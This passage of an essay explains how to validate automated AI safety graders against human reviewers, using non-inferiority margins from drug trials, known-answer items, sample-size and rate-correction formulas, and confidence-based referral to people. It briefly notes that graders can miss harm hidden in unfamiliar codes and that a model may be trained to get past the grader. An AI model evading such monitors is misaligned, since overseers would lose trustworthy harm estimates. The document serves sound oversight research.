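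*Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (2026) describes a judge of medical answers that shows the trade-off. On 120 answers, the judge flagged every answer that most clinicians called unsafe, but it flagged 44% of all the answers, while the clinicians flagged only 6.7%. About one in seven of its flags was correct. Such a judge could work as a first filter if people checked its flags, but its estimate of how often the model gives unsafe answers would be more than six times the clinicians' rate.

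### What M1 and M2 mean for a grader

The drug regulators' two margins carry over fairly well:

M1 = harmful items that human review catches − harmful items that the cheapest alternative catches

M2 = the largest part of that difference that it would be acceptable to lose

The cheapest alternative might be a keyword filter, an old classifier or no review at all. It must produce about as many false alarms as people do. Otherwise, flagging everything would be the best alternative, and human review would appear to add nothing.

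Suppose people catch 90% of harmful transcripts and a keyword filter catches 60%, with a 95% interval for the difference of 25 to 35 points. M1 is then 25 points, the cautious end of the interval. Requiring the judge to keep half of that benefit, as the FDA did for reteplase, would give a margin of 12.5 points, which would let misses rise from 100 to 225 a month. Few people would call that a successful replacement. The 2-point margin keeps at least 92% of M1.

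M1 is more useful as a warning. If the keyword filter already catches 89%, human review adds only one point, and a grader could pass with a 2-point margin while being worse than the filter. This is why the FDA requires that M2 never exceed M1. A company in this position should probably improve its human review before using it as a standard.

Like a drug's past benefit, M1 can become outdated. Reviewers who caught 90% of the harmful outputs from last year's model may catch far fewer of this year's if the harm has become subtler. The European Medicines Agency wants a stricter margin when a company expects its trial to differ from the earlier ones in ways that could shrink the old drug's effect. The same rule would be sensible for a grader if the transcripts it grades in everyday use will differ from those in the test set.

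### Items with known answers

If the human reviewers in a validation study are tired or badly trained, they may miss the same harmful transcripts as the grader. The two sets of labels then agree, but the study lacks assay sensitivity, the ability to distinguish a good grader from a bad one. Researchers can guard against this by mixing in items whose correct labels they already know, without telling the reviewers which ones they are. These items give the study the protection that a placebo group gives a drug trial.

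Known harmful items can come from investigated incidents, transcripts that specialists have studied at length, or testers who deliberately made a model misbehave. If reviewers catch 90 of 100 such items, their true detection rate is probably between about 82% and 95%, and the study could have revealed a much worse grader. If they catch only 60, high agreement between the grader and these reviewers means very little. Researchers should set the minimum detection rate before the study, just as the European Medicines Agency expects companies to plan in advance how they will assess assay sensitivity. Without known harmful items, researchers also couldn't know that people miss 10% of harmful cases, so they would have no basis for setting a margin on misses.

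Another easy check is to run a deliberately bad grader through the same study, such as one that never flags anything or flags at random. If the bad grader passes, the study can't show that a good one is acceptable.

Known-answer items have long been common in essay scoring, but they have weaknesses here. If testers write obvious examples, reviewers will catch them all and still miss the subtle harm in real transcripts. Reviewers may also look harder when they keep finding harm. Someone who catches 90% of harmful items in a study where half the items are harmful might catch a smaller share in ordinary work, where 1 in 1,000 is harmful. The study would then set the human standard for the grader too high, which is safer than setting it too low. Hiding a few known-answer items in reviewers' normal workload over several months would fix this.

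### How many harmful examples the test needs

The sample-size formula for a non-inferiority test applies to sensitivity if every item in the sample is harmful. With a one-sided error rate of 2.5% and 80% power, it is:

n = (1.96 + 0.842)² × D / margin²

Here D is the share of harmful examples that either the people or the grader catches, but not both, and the formula assumes that their true sensitivities are equal. With D at 10%, the numbers are:

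| Margin on sensitivity | Harmful examples needed | Random transcripts needed to find them, at 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | about 310 | 310,000 |
| 2 points | about 1,960 | 2 million |
| 1 point | about 7,850 | 7.8 million |

A 10% share of discordant items is fairly optimistic. If people and the grader each miss 10% of harmful examples and their mistakes are unrelated, D is 18%, and testing against the 2-point margin takes about 3,500 harmful examples.

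Reading two million transcripts at three minutes each would take 100,000 hours, or about 50 working years, and the readers would still miss some of the harm. Specificity is much easier to test because harmless transcripts are plentiful. A margin of half a percentage point, with 1% of items discordant, requires about 3,100 harmless transcripts.

Researchers therefore have to enrich the sample by collecting harmful examples in some way other than random drawing. The grader's own flags are a bad way to choose them, because harmful transcripts that it misses would rarely enter the sample. In the medical study with the overcautious judge, the researchers avoided this by choosing 72 answers based only on the question and prompt, favouring cases with missing information and prompts that pushed the model to commit itself. The judge caught all six answers that most clinicians called unsafe, but with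 only six examples, the 95% interval for its sensitivity runs from 61% to 100%. The enrichment barely raised the share of unsafe answers, from about 7% in the earlier sample of 120 to about 8%.

When a sample is enriched with examples from testers or incident reports, those examples may be easier to catch than the rest, because somebody managed to produce or notice them. Using several sources and reporting the sensitivity for each at least shows how much the result depends on where the examples came from.

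A random audit of transcripts that the grader has cleared is a weak safeguard at these rates. If people read 3,000 cleared transcripts and find no harm, the true rate could still be about 1 in 1,000, the same as before anyone used a grader. To show that no more than 100 harmful transcripts in a million get through, people would have to read about 30,000 and find none.

These figures also assume that the readers miss nothing. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) shows that a reviewer who notices every flaw would have to find none in about 60 transcripts to conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of transcripts have a flaw. A reviewer who notices half of the flaws would have to find none in about 120.

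For a grader that almost never fails, researchers can skip the comparison with people and bound its miss rate directly. If it catches all of 300 harmful examples, the upper limit is:

1 − 0.05^(1/300) = about 1%

This is quick, but only an excellent grader is likely to pass. Even a grader that misses 1 case in 1,000 has a 26% chance of missing at least one of the 300.

### Three ways to justify a margin

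The tests and medical studies described so far justify their margins by comparison with people, by an absolute minimum, or by the money the machine saves.

A margin set relative to human reviewers limits how much protection is lost when an automated grader replaces them, but when the reviewers are poor, it allows a poor grader. If people miss half of all harmful transcripts, a limit of 1.2 times their misses accepts a grader that misses 60%. The margin also depends on which reviewers the researchers choose. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, three raters judged 52%, 54% and 70% of the same answers appropriate, and the finding that the models were too lenient was weaker against the most generous clinician. The 18-point gap between the strictest and most generous raters is far larger than any margin considered here. Letting the margin grow with human disagreement, as Omar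 and colleagues do, makes the problem worse.

An absolute minimum, like the one for the diabetic eye test, avoids this. It also takes less data to test. If a grader's true sensitivity is 95%, about 240 harmful examples give an 80% chance of ruling out a sensitivity below 90%. But the minimum needs its own justification, and where people already miss very little, it can allow a grader that misses much more than they do.

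Calderon and colleagues set their margins partly by cost, and Omar and colleagues accept a small loss of agreement because model labels are cheaper and easier to obtain. This is reasonable for ordinary data labelling, but if the evaluator is meant to catch harm, it makes the amount of harm the evaluator is allowed to miss depend on how much human reviewers are paid.

The cost argument is stronger when the budget lets people read only some of the transcripts. Suppose about 1,000 of the million transcripts are harmful and people can read only 1% of the total. Those 10,000 transcripts contain about ten harmful ones, of which people catch nine. A grader with a sensitivity of only 70% that reads everything catches about 700. Refusing to use that grader would be absurd, even though it would fail any sensible non-inferiority test against human reviewers.

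I think the test and the decision are about different things. The comparison shows whether the grader can do a human reviewer's job on the same transcript, while the company has to choose between whole systems of review. The 700 catches are a good reason to run the grader on every transcript, but they don't justify telling people that its verdicts are as reliable as a human reviewer's, or ending the human review of the 1%. The company can keep the margin strict and weigh the benefit separately, as the European Medicines Agency advises for a drug's other advantages.

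For a grader that will replace people, the most defensible choice seems to be to require both a limit on misses relative to competent reviewers and an absolute minimum sensitivity. The margin on specificity can then be based on cost. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) is more cautious. It accepts substitution where the stakes are low and the quality being rated is well defined, but treats expert ratings as the standard for safety assessment.

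### No official margin

No regulator, standards body or government AI institute appears to have published a margin for safety graders. The closest thing to official advice is *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group that includes nine countries and the European Union. It recommends validating automated scoring against human judgments on a representative sample, and describes this as one of the most important steps in moving away from human grading, but gives no figure for how close the scores should be. The document mainly covers tests of what models can do. It leaves out attempts to break a model's safeguards and tests of how a model tends to behave, and safety graders are often used for both.

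A representative sample is also a poor way to check a grader for rare harm, because 1,000 transcripts would contain about one harmful example. The network's advice builds on draft guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which was open for comment until March 31, 2026, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*.

When researchers do publish a threshold, it can be little more than a convenient number. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* calls its 5% limit arbitrary. An arbitrary limit is acceptable for finding broken test questions, but a company that uses a grader to decide whether a model is safe to release should be able to explain how it chose its limit.

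### Correcting a rate when the grader fails

A grader that fails its margin can still help to estimate how often a model does something harmful, if people label some of the same outputs. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a formula from 1978 that epidemiologists apply to imperfect medical tests:

corrected rate = (flag rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

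The grader with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity flags 10,890 of the million transcripts, or 1.089%, which is almost 11 times the true rate. The formula gives (0.01089 − 0.01) / 0.89 = 0.1%, which is the true rate.

Prediction-powered inference works differently. It adds the average difference between human and grader labels, measured on the labelled outputs, to the grader's rate for all outputs:

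corrected rate = grader's rate on all outputs + (human rate − grader's rate on labelled outputs)

This method is often more precise, but the labelled outputs have to resemble the rest. Suppose half the transcripts in the labelled sample are harmful, compared with 0.1% in ordinary use. People flag 50% of the sample and the grader flags 45.5%, so the method adds 4.5 percentage points to the grader's rate in ordinary use and reports a harm rate of 5.6% instead of 0.1%. Researchers can fix this by weighting the labelled items if they know how likely each one was to enter the sample, but they usually don't know this when the examples came from testers or incident reports. Lee and colleagues' formula avoids this problem because it uses only the error rates within harmful and harmless items. But it assumes that these error rates are the same in the sample as in ordinary use, so a sample of unusually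 easy examples would still bias its estimate.

Both methods can only be as precise as the data allow. The table shows the standard error of the estimated harm rate for the same grader, assuming that people label a random sample and the grader labels a very large number of outputs.

| Method | 10% of outputs harmful, 500 human labels | 0.1% of outputs harmful, 2,000 human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 1.3 points | 0.07 points |
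| Correction for sensitivity and specificity | 0.7 points | 0.25 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 0.6 points | 0.22 points |

The grader roughly halves the uncertainty when harm is common, but researchers would do better to use the 2,000 human labels alone when harm is rare. A small error in the estimated specificity, multiplied by a million harmless transcripts, then outweighs the few harmful ones. By Lee and colleagues' condition, if 1 in 1,000 transcripts were harmful, a grader with equal sensitivity and specificity would need about 99.9% on both to beat human labels alone. Most of that requirement falls on specificity, since a sensitivity of 90% would be enough if specificity were above about 99.93%.

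Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, a collection of people's votes between two chatbots' answers. None was accurate enough to beat using human labels alone, though the strongest, including Claude Opus 4.6, came close. On an easier benchmark, the much weaker GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough, so the result depends on the task as well as the judge.

Often the aim is to decide whether a model's harm rate is below a limit. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, designed a test for this that puts the burden of proof on the model, by assuming that its rate is at or above the limit. They convert the limit into the flag rate that the grader would report there, then subtract an allowance for uncertainty:

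converted limit = (1 − specificity) + (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × limit

With the same grader and a limit of 5%, the converted limit is 0.01 + 0.89 × 0.05, or 5.45%. If people have labelled 500 random outputs and the grader has labelled another 10,000, the allowance is about 0.9 points. The model passes only if the grader flags fewer than about 4.5% of its outputs, which corresponds to a harm rate of about 3.9%. With the 500 human labels alone, the observed harm rate would have to be below about 3.4%, so the grader makes it easier for a safe model to pass here.

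In Feng and colleagues' experiments on toxic comments, hate speech and chatbot safety, the test kept wrongful passes at about 5%, but it usually passed fewer of the safe models than prediction-powered methods did. Feng and colleagues accept this because their method shows how good the judge is and which of its errors causes problems. They warn that the approximations behind the test may become unreliable when failures are rare, and that researchers who use the same labels to choose a judge and certify a model will pass too many unsafe models. The method also assumes that the human labels are correct.

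*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that even a small leftover bias can put the wrong model ahead when two models are nearly tied.

### Referring doubtful cases to people

Correcting a rate doesn't identify any more harmful transcripts. If the grader's job is to find them and it fails the margin, it is better to use its verdicts only where its confidence is high.

Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, show how to do this with a guaranteed rate of agreement. The user chooses a target, such as 85% agreement with people, and an acceptable risk of missing it, such as 10%. The procedure then has four steps:

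1. Collect a few hundred human-labelled items, and have the judge label them and give a confidence score for each.
2. Set a very high confidence threshold, and calculate an upper limit for the judge's rate of disagreement on the items above it.
3. Lower the threshold in small steps, and stop before the upper limit exceeds 15%.
4. In ordinary use, accept the judge's verdict only above that threshold.

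The confidence score has to be meaningful, but models greatly overstated their confidence when asked for it. Jung and colleagues instead showed the judge examples labelled by several different people, one person at a time, and averaged the probabilities it gave. This roughly halved the error in GPT-4's confidence on one benchmark.

On Chatbot Arena, GPT-4 agreed with people on about 78% of all items. With a target of 85% agreement, the selective method judged 63% of the items and met the target in 91% of 1,000 repeated trials. People also agreed less with each other on the items it left unjudged. The models are old, but the guarantee doesn't depend on which model is used, and a better one would be able to judge more items.

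Jung and colleagues pass items that cheap models are uncertain about to stronger models, and leave any that are still uncertain without a verdict. For a safety grader, people would have to judge those items. Like any overall agreement rate, the one they guarantee can also be high even if the grader misses every harmful transcript. If 1 transcript in 1,000 is harmful, a grader that confidently clears everything meets a 99% target.

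The same procedure can protect against misses if researchers run it on harmful examples only. They would start with a grader that refers every transcript to people, then let it clear the transcripts that look safest, stopping before the upper limit on the share of harmful examples cleared exceeds, say, 1%. With 300 harmful examples, clearing even one would push the upper limit above 1%. People would read the transcripts the grader didn't clear. If they miss 10% of the harmful ones, the whole system misses at most about 1% + 0.99 × 10%, or 10.9%. That is 109 transcripts a month instead of 100, within the 2-point margin. The system saves money only if the grader can clear most of the harmless transcripts at that threshold.

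Referral doesn't catch harmful content that the grader confidently judges harmless, such as a code it has never seen. The 1% limit covers such cases only as far as the 300 examples include them.

### When to test again, and against whom

A change in the grader's version, its prompt, its rating scale or the rule it enforces is a reason to test again.

Changes in the system being graded are easier to overlook, because nobody has touched the grader. *Grading the Grader* (2026) describes a grader that recognized 97% of a data-analysis agent's correct answers, but only 35% when given the agent's wordier first output. That grader checked for correctness, not harm, but a safety grader could similarly miss a dangerous step in a long transcript. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* recommends that anyone who reuses one human-labelled set for several models justify doing so.

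Old results can hold for new models. Jung and colleagues set their thresholds on answers from one group of chatbots and tested them on answers from others, and the guarantee still held more than 90% of the time. But those were ordinary chatbots answering ordinary questions. A model trained or prompted to get past the grader is a harder case.

Between full tests, a company can mix known harmful examples into the grader's normal work. If the grader usually misses 10% of them and receives 300 a month, it should miss about 30, and chance alone would rarely push the number above 40. Missing 50 would be a good reason to stop and investigate. The company has to keep the examples private and replace them regularly, or developers may end up tuning the grader to them.

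Testing each new grader against the one it replaces is convenient because the old grader's labels are free, but small permitted losses can add up. If people miss 10% of harmful transcripts and each of five successive graders loses the full 2 points allowed relative to its predecessor, the fifth misses 20%, even though all five passed their tests. As with successive drugs, this is unlikely if the tests are sound, but it becomes more likely if the test examples grow easier or more outdated over time.

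The old grader's mistakes also become part of the standard, so a better grader may fail. Testing every version on examples that people have labelled or investigated avoids both problems. The main ongoing work is adding new examples as the harm changes.
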